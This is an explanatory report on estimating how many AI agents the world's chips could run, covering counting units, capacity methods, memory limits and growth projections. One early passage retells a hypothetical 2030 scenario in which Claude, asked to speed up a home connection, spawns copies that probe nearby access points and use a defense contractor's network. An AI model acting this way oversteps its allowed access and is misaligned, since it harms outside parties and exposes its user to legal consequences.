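# How many AI agents could work in a fast-growing economy, and what would coordinate them

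## What is being projected, and the terms needed

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human supervision. Companies already pay to run agents that write software, answer customers and search through documents. Raising and educating a human worker takes about two decades, while starting another agent takes seconds if the trained model and a spare chip to run it on are available.

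A forecaster who expects AI to do most of the work that people now do therefore has to predict how many AI workers there will be and what will organize them. They could be organized by very large firms, by markets in which agents trade with one another, or by laws and institutions that do not exist yet.

Both questions depend on what kind of AI arrives. The research organization RAND has modeled two extreme cases: a Tool World, where AI only assists people, and an Agent World, where agents perform tasks at least as well as humans and can replicate themselves. The number of agents matters mainly in something like the Agent World, since growth forecasts don't count the running copies of tools such as spreadsheet programs.

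### Terms

Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. When a lawyer pastes in a contract and gets a summary back, the chips are doing inference. Developers measure a model's input and output text in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word memo is roughly 1,000 tokens. Tokens also give a crude way to compare models with people. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI computing, assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day.

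For the purpose of counting, an AI agent is one running session of an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. For example, an accountant might start a session to reconcile the invoices for March. The session opens the files, compares them with the bank records, writes to two suppliers about missing documents and stops when the books balance. The whole session counts as one agent. Li and Bye (2026) use the same unit in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, an article for Epoch AI. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an agent more broadly, as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. That definition can't be used for counting because it doesn't specify where one agent ends and the next begins.

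A copy is one of many agents that run the same trained model. If the accountant starts twelve sessions, one for each month, the twelve copies have different tasks but the same skills and weaknesses. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, point out that the errors of copies may correlate, so that they do not cancel out. All twelve copies may make the same mistake, whereas twelve human bookkeepers will tend to make different ones.

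Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most of the cognitive work that people do for pay. A system that could handle four fifths of the office work at an insurance company, and about as much elsewhere, would qualify. It would not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires a system to equal or surpass humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. When reading other projections, it helps to check which definition they assume, because the remaining fifth of the work may be a bottleneck, an input that more agents cannot replace and that therefore limits output.

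High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory attached to AI chips. It holds the model and the working record of every session in progress, so a chip whose memory is full cannot take on more agents, no matter how fast it computes. If a chip has 280 gigabytes of this memory, the model fills 200 and each session needs 4, the chip has room for 20 agents. The memory is also scarce, and Li and Bye treat its supply as the limit on how many AI chips manufacturers can produce.

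Explosive growth is growth of world output of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines it relative to today's frontier economies, as growth an order of magnitude greater than is typical there, with output as statistical agencies measure it. The exact threshold depends on the baseline. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), which would put the threshold at 31%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes 2.07% as the historical trend, which would put it nearer 21%. The difference matters little here. World output doubles in about 23 years at 3.1% annual growth and is 36% larger after a decade, while at 30% it doubles in under three years and is almost fourteen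 times as large after a decade.

### What counts as one agent

People are easy to count because each of them has one body. AI agents are harder to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets Claude, Anthropic's model, speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service built on an OpenAI model, and a cluster of small, cheap agents running the Chinese model Qwen probes nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some part of this group used a defense contractor's network. Claude could be counted here as one agent or eighteen, and the Qwen agents could be counted separately or as parts of a larger agent.

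Arbel and colleagues list six difficulties, most of which make agents as hard to count as they are to judge in court. Agents work in swarms. They form teams that run on models from different companies. Developers can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory piece by piece until none of the original remains. Some agents last for seconds and others for years. A user can copy the model alone, the model with its instructions, or the whole history of a session too. Finally, outsiders cannot read an agent's goals from the billions of numbers that make up its model. This matters because Arbel and colleagues want the law to draw its boundaries around groups of AI systems that share goals. That may be a good idea for courts, but it is of little use to a forecaster, who cannot observe the goals of a hundred million sessions.

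So the number of agents depends heavily on which unit we choose to call "one agent". Halden Marine, an invented company, insures ships and has 40 employees. Each employee has a persistent assistant, which keeps its own memory and mailbox for months and starts sessions when needed. At eleven on a Tuesday morning, 30 of the assistants are busy. Each busy assistant is running ten sessions, one that plans the job and nine that do parts of it. The planning sessions run on an expensive model and the others on a cheap one. Halden has also opened three accounts in a public register of AI agents, one for each department that signs contracts through them.

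| Unit | Halden's count | Question that the unit suits |
|---|---|---|
| Running session | 300 | How much hardware does the work need? |
| Persistent assistant | 40 | How does the AI workforce compare with the staff? |
| Model with all its copies | 2 | How far could a single flaw spread? |
| Account in a register | 3 | Who answers for a contract? |

Each of these counts is correct, but different events change them. If Halden's programmers split every job into nineteen parts instead of nine, the number of sessions doubles to 600, even though the company insures no more ships. If Halden replaces the expensive model overnight, every planning session the next morning runs on the new model, but the employees still have the same 40 assistants with the same memories.

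Published sources differ in the same way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents deployed products, so a coding product with a million users would be one entry. The register is the least realistic part of the example for now, because, as Hadfield and Koh note, agents have no counterpart to the identity and registration systems that people and firms rely on.

The session is the natural unit for a projection that starts from chips, because sessions fill the chips' memory. But as Halden's programmers showed, splitting the same work into more sessions inflates the count. Counting agent hours helps, because if 600 sessions finish in half the time that 300 used to take, the total number of hours is the same.

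### Capacity, employed agents and full-time equivalents

Even after fixing the unit, a forecaster can mean three different things by the size of the AI workforce.

Agent capacity is the number of agents that existing chips could run at once. Suppose Halden rents enough chips to run 1,000. Employed agents are those that someone finds worth paying to run, and Halden has 300 on Tuesday morning. Full-time equivalents are the agent hours worked in a week divided by 40. If Halden runs 300 agents during the week's 50 office hours and 60 during the other 118 hours, they work 22,080 agent hours, or 552 full-time equivalents. Running all 1,000 agents without a break would yield 4,200.

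Halden could therefore announce that it has 300, 552, 1,000 or 4,200 digital workers, and defend each number. The largest is fourteen times the smallest. Much of the spread arises because a week has 168 hours, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. The same factor explains how Li and Bye can equate the hours of 1.9 billion agents running nonstop with the working hours of 8 billion people.

The number of agents a machine can sustain depends on the model and the speed required of each agent, so a capacity figure means little unless it states both. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, has a benchmark that fixes the speed and then measures how many agents a system can sustain. For the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the speeds are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second for each agent, and the same machine can sustain more agents at the slower speeds. The figure of 240,000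 tokens a day for a human works out at about 8 a second, so even the slowest setting is more than twice the assumed speed of human thought.

The estimate also depends on which chips are included. Epoch AI cautions that its data on high-bandwidth memory cover chips shipped, some of which enter service late or never. Developers also need chips for training and experiments. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that around 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to inference.

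Only employed agents add to output, but their number is harder to estimate, because an agent gets work only if the work is worth more to somebody than the cost of running it. Li and Bye say the key uncertainty in their estimate is whether demand will grow fast enough to use the new hardware or there will be a glut of agents. MIT Media Lab's *The Invisible Economy* points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment and has no framework for measuring what AI agents can do or their effect on the economy.

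Full-time equivalents measure time rather than work done. In November 2026 Kelly Hong of Epoch AI published a test of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from the institute's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee. On other tasks, an hour of an agent's time is worth far more than an hour of a person's. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 could do debugging for $1 to $10 that would take a software engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100 in pay. Four thousand full-time equivalents might therefore do the work of many more than four thousand people in one department and no useful work in another.

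### Why the number matters for growth

No country can double its human workforce in a year, but manufacturers can double the stock of AI chips in that time, and some companies have expanded their computing even faster. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If labor is what limits growth, and if agents can fully substitute for people, the workforce could grow about as fast as the stock of chips, and the economy could grow many times faster than it does now. Both conditions are strong, and current models do not meet the second. The initial effect would depend on how much computing power each agent needs. *Counting AGIs* describes two extremes. If AGI needs so much that only a few copies can run, the economy would look much the same the day after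 AGI arrives. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, though the increase would be closer to three quarters, since the US had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

### The order of the task

The steps of a projection have a natural order, because most of them need the result of the one before.

1. Count the agents that today's chips could run.
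2. Project how fast that number will grow, and ask whether there is paid work for so many.
3. Estimate the effect on the growth of output.
4. Find the likely form of organization, from a few giant firms to open markets of agents.
5. Test the result against evidence from groups of agents that already exist.
6. Choose the rules that divide compute and tasks among agents and make someone answerable for them.
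7. Settle who owns the agents and receives the income.

The quality of the evidence varies a good deal. The count of agents is based on measured chip shipments, memory and benchmark speeds, but it is still imprecise. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI alone had a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 digital workers to about 300 million. Projections of capacity extend measured trends, but there is much less evidence for projecting demand because statistics on employed agents are lacking.

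Estimates of growth feed measured quantities into theoretical models, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* warns that this means extrapolating the models well beyond the range in which economists have validated them. Predictions about how agents will be organized rest almost entirely on theory. Economists explain the limits on the size of firms by factors such as slow communication and the human dislike of work, and Hadfield and Koh argue that agents may have neither. This has to be tested, and in 2025 Hadfield and Koh found few benchmarks for how agents perform in groups. Tests on existing groups of agents provide some measurements, but a forecaster still has to judge how far results from small groups apply to an economy of millions. The choice of rules draws on economic theory and on the legal history of firms and markets. The distribution of income can partly be calculated from who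 owns the chips and the models, but ownership is also partly a political decision.

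## Counting the agents that a stock of chips can run

Every estimate of agent capacity comes down to one division:

agents = usable computing resource ÷ resource that one agent needs

The number of agents that a stock of chips can run is the usable amount of a resource divided by the amount each agent needs. The resource may be arithmetic, memory, tokens, or bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read from its memory. The usable amount excludes chips that are training models, standing idle or waiting for a data center to open. Because an agent needs arithmetic, memory and bandwidth at the same time, a careful forecaster does the division for each of them and uses the smallest result.

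The number of agents a chip can run depends on how fast they have to be. The chip in the earlier example had 280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of 200 gigabytes and 20 sessions of 4 gigabytes each. To produce one more token for every session, it has to read the model and each session's record once, 280 gigabytes in all. If it can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, it can do this about 29 times a second, so each of the 20 agents gets about 29 tokens a second. If customers require 35, the chip can read only about 229 gigabytes each time, enough for the model and 7 sessions, so it can run only 7 agents.

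Published estimates range from about a hundred thousand agents to almost two billion. They use five methods, and little of the gap comes from disagreement about facts.

### Reusing the chips that trained the model

Training a leading model occupies a large part of a company's chips for months. When training ends, the same chips can run the model. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power used to train it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

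A number of this size follows from assuming that training takes 10³⁰ operations (single additions or multiplications) and that a running copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years. The number of simultaneous copies depends on how fast the chips work. If they took 100 days to do the training, they could do the same amount of computation in another 100 days by running nearly 1.2 billion copies at once.

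The result also increases with the size of the training run. Dean (2025) expected a leading company to train a model with 2 × 10²⁸ operations between April 2026 and March 2027, in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. If each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second, that much computation could run only 6 million copies for a year.

A language model's training run gives an estimate of how many agents the same chips can run, without a guess about what a human-level copy requires. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text, and generating a token takes two. Training on a token therefore takes three times as much computing as generating one, whatever the model's size, so the computing power that trained a model on 30 trillion tokens can generate 90 trillion. If the training took 100 days,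 the chips can generate 0.9 trillion tokens a day. At 240,000 tokens per human workday, that matches the thinking of 3.75 million people. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, so the real number would be lower. At a third of the efficiency, it would be 1.25 million.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reached a similar order of magnitude in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected the resources used to train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and called these instances a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Speed matters as much as number, because two million instances at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking in an hour as 100 million people.

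*Counting AGIs* (2024) argues for counting only the chips from one training run, because competing companies would hold on to the other chips and a government with AGI might refuse to run it on machines outside its control. If two or three projects reach AGI, the count doubles or triples. However, a company whose agents could do any remote job would earn more from a rented chip than other customers could, so it could outbid them for most of the world's supply. Long contracts would slow this down, though it is hard to say by how much.

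Counting the world's AI chips instead of only OpenAI's multiplies the total by almost 14. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI put OpenAI's stock at about 1.1 million of these units in late 2025, while the world had 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

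### Dividing by the computing rate of a brain

Another way to estimate the denominator is to ask how many operations per second a computer would need to match a human brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough. One of his methods gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, applied the central figure to OpenAI for comparison with their own method. They estimated that the company's inference chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. A brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the chips could run about 116,000 brains, which they round to 100,000. Carlsmith's full range gives between 1,200 and 12 million. If all 15 million H100-equivalents in the world ran agents, the central figure would give about 3.6 million brains.

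The brain method gives far too low a count for agents built on today's language models, which need much less computation. Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Running it at the speed of human thought, about 8 tokens a second, would take 0.8 to 5 trillion operations a second, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than the figure for the brain. Someone who expects AGI to work very differently from today's language models may still prefer the brain method, since GPT-5's operations per token are a poor guide to such a system.

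### Counting tokens

Denain and colleagues' preferred method divides the number of tokens that a company's models generate in a day by the number of tokens that a day of human work is worth. They estimated each number in two ways.

The estimate of GPT-5's output starts with the hardware. About 44% of OpenAI's 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 480,000, were available for inference. Chips running a model reach only part of their advertised speed. At 5% to 30% of that speed, these chips would perform the 10²⁵ operations a day mentioned above. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

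The second way to estimate the same number is from usage. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch AI expected about 4 billion a day by September. At an average of 4,000 tokens per message, ChatGPT would account for 16 trillion tokens a day. Programs that call the model directly might add another 4 trillion, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. This is at least plausible, since Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day. The comparison is loose, however, because Google's total very likely includes text given to its models as well as text they generated.

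Now for the human side. At 240,000 tokens per workday, the answer is

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers.

This treats a token from GPT-5 as equal in value to a token of human thought. The alternative is to look at finished tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI models, has a set of software tasks with known human completion times. For a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and

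19 trillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 2.4 million workers,
19 trillion ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 24 million workers.

Neither measure is clearly the right one. GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens on METR's tasks as a person would think while doing them, but Epoch AI notes that it translates with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. Combining the measures gave a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the range from the software tasks and far below 80 million, so anyone who trusts the comparison with human thinking speed would expect a much higher number.

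Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. It is also about 70 times the result of the brain method on the same hardware. (The post itself says 500 times, which would fit the "tens of millions" of workers in its subtitle better than the 7 million in its text.)

Each of these 7 million workers completes one human workday per calendar day. Because they work seven days a week and a full-time human works five, they amount to 9.8 million full-time equivalents. Multiplying by 4.2 to account for both nights and weekends would count the nights twice, since the 7 million figure already includes the tokens that the chips produce overnight.

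Since 2025 the method has become harder to use because agents reread their instructions, files and earlier steps before each new step. Downing (2026) reported in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, while humans used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already seen. An agent that takes 50 steps, rereading 100,000 tokens before each step and writing 500 at each, processes just over 5 million tokens but writes only 25,000. At 240,000 tokens per human workday, that is 21 workdays if we count all the tokens processed, but about a tenth of a workday if we count only those written.

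### Memory and serving benchmarks

An agent can avoid most of the work of rereading earlier text if the chip keeps a record of that text in memory. In *AgentX*, a benchmark based on recorded coding sessions, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found that the system could fetch from such records more than 95% of what it looked up. But the records take up memory for as long as the session lasts. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for agents, calls the resulting limit the memory capacity wall and describes it as extremely important for agents in particular.

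The number of sessions that fit in a chip's memory depends heavily on the length of each session's record. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The model takes up 500 gigabytes, and the record of an 8,000-token session takes up 0.28 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips, a recent design, has 20,700 gigabytes of memory. With the model loaded, the rack has room for about 72,000 such sessions, or 1,000 per chip. An agent working through a large codebase may have a record of 128,000 tokens, which takes up 16 times as much memory. The rack then has room for 4,500 sessions, or 63 per chip.

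Those figures are upper limits because they ignore speed. Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6 and each user got at least 35 tokens a second. They could generate 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. Dividing by 35 gives at most 570 million simultaneous sessions with 8,000 tokens of input, or about 170 per chip, and 14 million with 128,000, or about 4 per chip. The calculation uses efficiencies fitted to 111 test runs on real hardware, but it assumes the chips process the whole input of each request from the beginning. Agents with stored records mostly avoid this, so the figure of 4 is probably too low for them.

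A benchmark such as Artificial Analysis's is more direct, because it counts the agents that a real machine can sustain. Besides setting a speed, the test requires 95% of requests to receive their first token within 10 seconds at the slowest setting and within 3 at the fastest. Wccftech reported Nvidia's results with DeepSeek V4 Pro as 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200, a chip from 2024. That is a 41-fold difference, but Nvidia advertises an advantage of only up to 20 times, because it compares agents per megawatt and the newer chips draw more power.

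Measures of raw arithmetic miss much of this improvement. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity for serving agents grew nearly twice as much as computing power that year. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore rates chips by their memory and the connections between them as well as their arithmetic. If serving capacity keeps growing faster than computing power, a count in H100-equivalents will understate the number of agents by more each year.

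The most recent estimate of agent capacity, from October 2026, combines memory and benchmarks. Li and Bye describe the calculation:

1. Project how much high-bandwidth memory manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027.
2. Work out how many GB300-equivalent chips could be built with it.
3. Multiply by the number of agents that one such chip can run at the same time.

The chips could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models, the most capable available, or about 1.9 billion on the efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, breaks the range down by model and puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the low end, with 30 to 60 million agents.

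Nobody outside the developers can run a closed model such as Fable 5 on a rack of chips and count the agents, but outsiders can estimate the number from costs. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a catalog of the institute's research, lists the cost of an agent-hour as a third input, alongside memory supply and serving benchmarks. If a chip rents for $4 an hour and an hour of one agent costs the developer $2 in computing, the chip must be running two agents.

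The published totals also allow a rough check on the number of agents per chip. If the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro assumes close to Nvidia's figure of 57.5 agents per chip, then 1.9 billion agents imply about 33 million GB300-equivalent chips with a total of 9.5 billion gigabytes of memory. The same chips would each run between one and five frontier agents. This reconstruction may be off, but on these numbers an error of one agent per chip in the frontier figure would shift the frontier total by 33 million.

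These agents are sessions that run without a break, so each works 168 hours a week, as many as 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time employees. The frontier estimate becomes 140 to 720 million full-time equivalents, and the DeepSeek estimate becomes 8 billion. Idle time reduces these figures proportionally. If the 33 million agents at the bottom of the frontier range were busy 30% of the time, they would work the hours of 42 million employees rather than 140 million.

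### Fewer but faster copies

Developers can also use a stock of chips to run fewer agents at higher speed. Dean worked through this choice for an imagined leading company at the end of 2027. The company has 15% to 20% of the world's computing power and devotes 6% of its share to AI agents that do AI research. Dean assumes that it runs a model with 10 trillion parameters, which takes up 5 terabytes, on a very large inference chip of its own design with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second.

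Suppose first that the company wants to run as many copies as possible on 1,000 of these chips. Each chip holds the whole model and has 11 terabytes left for session records, enough for 440 sessions, so the 1,000 chips can run 440,000 copies. The chip has to read 16 terabytes to generate one token for each of its copies. It reads 720 terabytes a second, so each copy gets 45 tokens a second.

To get the fastest copies instead, the company spreads each model over 10 chips and runs only 10 sessions on it, which reduces the total to 1,000 copies. Ten chips together can read 7,200 terabytes a second, and each token requires reading about 5.3 terabytes, so each copy produces around 1,350 tokens a second.

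| Setting | Copies | Tokens a second for each | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most copies | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Fastest copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Making each copy 30 times as fast cuts total output to about a fifteenth. A company might accept that when each step of a job depends on the one before, since extra agents can't start a step until the previous one is finished. Large teams also have to divide their work and combine the results. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that this could cap research progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

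Dean expects the company to settle between the two extremes. The forecast's summary gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Its detailed figures for the last quarter of 2027 give 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is also about 50 times the 8 tokens a second that Epoch AI assumed for people. Both estimates depend on the rapid progress in the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a model with 2 trillion parameters becomes vastly more capable than any human researcher by the end of 2027. The tradeoff between copies and speed holds for any chip, regardless of the scenario.

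### Why the results differ so much

| Method | Chips | Result | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of training compute (2022) | Those that trained the first human-level AI | Several hundred million | A copy running for a year |
| Brain | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 100,000 | A brain running day and night |
| Tokens, by finished tasks | The same | 2.4 to 24 million | One human workday per day |
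| Tokens, by thinking speed | The same | 80 million | One human workday per day |
| Memory, frontier models | World shipments, 2025 to 2027 | 33 to 171 million | A session running nonstop |
| Memory, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same | 1.9 billion | A session running nonstop |
| Fewer but faster copies | 6% of one company's computing, late 2027 | 1 million | A session at 50 times human speed |

The three results for OpenAI's chips in 2025 are the most useful to compare because they assume the same hardware. They range from 100,000 to 80 million agents, and this 800-fold gap comes entirely from different assumptions about how much computing it takes to replace a person. Narrowing it would require better evidence on how many tokens agents need for ordinary work, rather than more data on chip sales.

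The memory estimates are larger mainly because they cover three years of world hardware shipments, while the other estimates cover only one company's inference chips. The choice between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Fable 5 alone changes the memory estimates by a factor of 30 to 60.

Dean's number looks so modest because it counts very fast agents. In the detailed version, 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second generate 22 trillion tokens a day. That is slightly more than the 19 trillion a day that Denain and colleagues estimated for all of OpenAI in 2025. They divided their figure by human thinking speed and got 80 million workers. The two counts are compatible because they apply different speeds to nearly the same flow of tokens.

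### Usual errors

Full-time equivalents measure only time, so it is a mistake to read them as output. Suppose that 100 agents each spend an hour on a task that would take a person an hour, that half of them succeed, and that a person needs 15 minutes to check each result. The agents complete work that would have taken a person 50 hours, but checking all 100 results takes 25 hours, so the 100 agent-hours save 25 human hours.

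Ignoring speed can also lead to an error in the other direction. A DeepSeek agent running at 180 tokens a second generates text at more than 20 times the assumed speed of human thought, and nine times as fast as an agent running at 20 tokens a second. Yet both agents are counted the same way, as one agent each, or as 4.2 full-time equivalents each if they run all week.

Many headlines also rest on the assumption that every chip runs agents, but companies also use AI chips to train models, run experiments, recommend videos and place advertisements. When Li and Bye tested their estimate against possible revenues, they assumed that only 20% of the computing power would serve paying customers. If the same share applies to agents, the range of 33 to 171 million falls to 7 to 34 million. A worldwide count also covers far more chips than the best-known developers use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together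 used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI.

Some accounts combine the number of agents that a weak model allows with the abilities of a strong one. The figure of two billion agents assumes that they run on DeepSeek V4 Pro, while agents as good as the best model available would number some tens of millions. A forecaster can use either figure, or a mixture in which weaker agents do the simple tasks, but adding weaker agents leaves fewer chips for stronger ones. If half of the chips run Fable 5 and half run DeepSeek V4 Pro, the result is 15 to 30 million strong agents and 950 million weaker ones.

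### A checklist for published counts

1. Does the count cover one company's chips or the world's, and are they running or only shipped?
2. What share of them serves agents?
3. Which resource sets the limit, and would another run out sooner?
4. Which model do the agents run, and can that model do the work in question?
5. How many tokens a second does each agent get, and how long a record does it keep?
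6. If the count starts from tokens, do they include text that agents merely reread?
7. Is the unit a session, a human workday or a year of running time, and does it already include nights and weekends?
8. How far does the answer move if the least certain input is ten times larger or smaller?

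## Projecting how fast the number grows and whether there is work for them

Manufacturers ship more AI chips every quarter, and developers keep changing the models that run on them, so a count of agents goes out of date within months. A forecaster can project it by splitting it into four drivers:

N = C × s × u / c

The number of agents at work at an average moment is N = s × u × C ÷ c. C is the stock of chips, measured in computing power or memory bandwidth, and c is the amount of that resource one agent needs, so C ÷ c is agent capacity. The share of the stock that its owners give to agents is s, and utilization, u, is the fraction of the time those chips are busy.

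Yearly growth factors combine in the same way. If the stock triples, the share given to agents rises from 20% to 30%, utilization stays the same and each agent needs twice as much, then N grows by a factor of 3 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 2.25. Neither the share s nor the utilization u can exceed 1, so if they start at 20% and 40%, together they can multiply N by at most 12.5 in total. A projection that runs for more than a few years therefore depends almost entirely on the stock, C, and the amount each agent needs, c.

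### How fast the stock of chips grows

The total computing power of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Josh You later found, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

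Emberson measured the stock and You measured the additions to it, and the two grow at different rates. Suppose the stock grew 3.3-fold in 2025 to reach 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, 10.5 million of them added that year. If additions then grow 2.5-fold a year, 26 million arrive in 2026 and 65 million in 2027. The stock grows 2.7-fold in the first year and 2.6-fold in the second, to about 106 million. If it instead kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach 163 million. The lower figure is close to Dean's forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027, which assumed 2.25-fold growth a year.

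The slower rate seems a somewhat better guide for the next two years. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Other manufacturers have sped up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes with Google doubled in total computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

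Total memory bandwidth has grown faster than total computing power. Epoch AI multiplied quarterly chip shipments by the bandwidth of each chip and found that the total grew 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. The hardest part was separating sales of Nvidia's H100 and H200, which Nvidia reports together even though the H200 has 76% more memory. Epoch AI inferred the mix from six public clues, such as reports on when H200 deliveries began.

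Li found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. This is the most relevant measure, but it covers a single year in which the newest racks of connected chips replaced designs that served agents poorly. The next generation may not repeat the jump. Epoch AI projected capacity several years ahead, holding the AI model and the length of requests fixed. It assumed that computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year and bandwidth 4.1-fold, and found that capacity would grow about 3.4-fold a year because the slower-growing input eventually limits it.

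### Falling prices, and how to avoid counting hardware twice

Developers also learn to get the same performance from less hardware, which lowers c. Nobody outside the companies can observe this directly, so forecasters usually use prices instead. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall over a year.

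In early 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models could score 75% on an exam of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years.

Multiplying this by the growth of the chip stock gives 3.3 × 13 = 43 times as many agents each year. That calculation counts better chips twice, because they contribute both to the 3.3-fold growth in the stock's computing power and to the fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year on a similar set of benchmarks, and attributes the fall to a combination of more efficient hardware, more efficient algorithms and economic forces such as competition.

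There are two consistent ways to do the calculation:

- **In physical units.** Measure C in computing power and reduce c only by the gains from better models and software.
- **In money.** Replace C with the dollars spent on running agents, and divide by the cost of an agent-hour, which then may include every kind of improvement.

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years, which means it grows about 1.32-fold a year. If the stock's computing power grows 3.3-fold, spending on it must grow about 2.5-fold. Calculating in money gives 2.5 × 13 = 33, so the double counting inflates the result by about a third in one year and by three quarters in two. The error is larger when starting from Li's 4.6, because that figure includes more of the improvement in hardware.

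Even 33 is too high as a forecast of the number of agents. Part of the fall in price comes from thinner profit margins, which don't free up any chips. Another part comes from models that need fewer tokens to answer a question. Their sessions finish sooner, so the same chips complete more work without running more sessions at once. The fall in price is also for a fixed level of performance, and most buyers of AI don't stay at last year's level.

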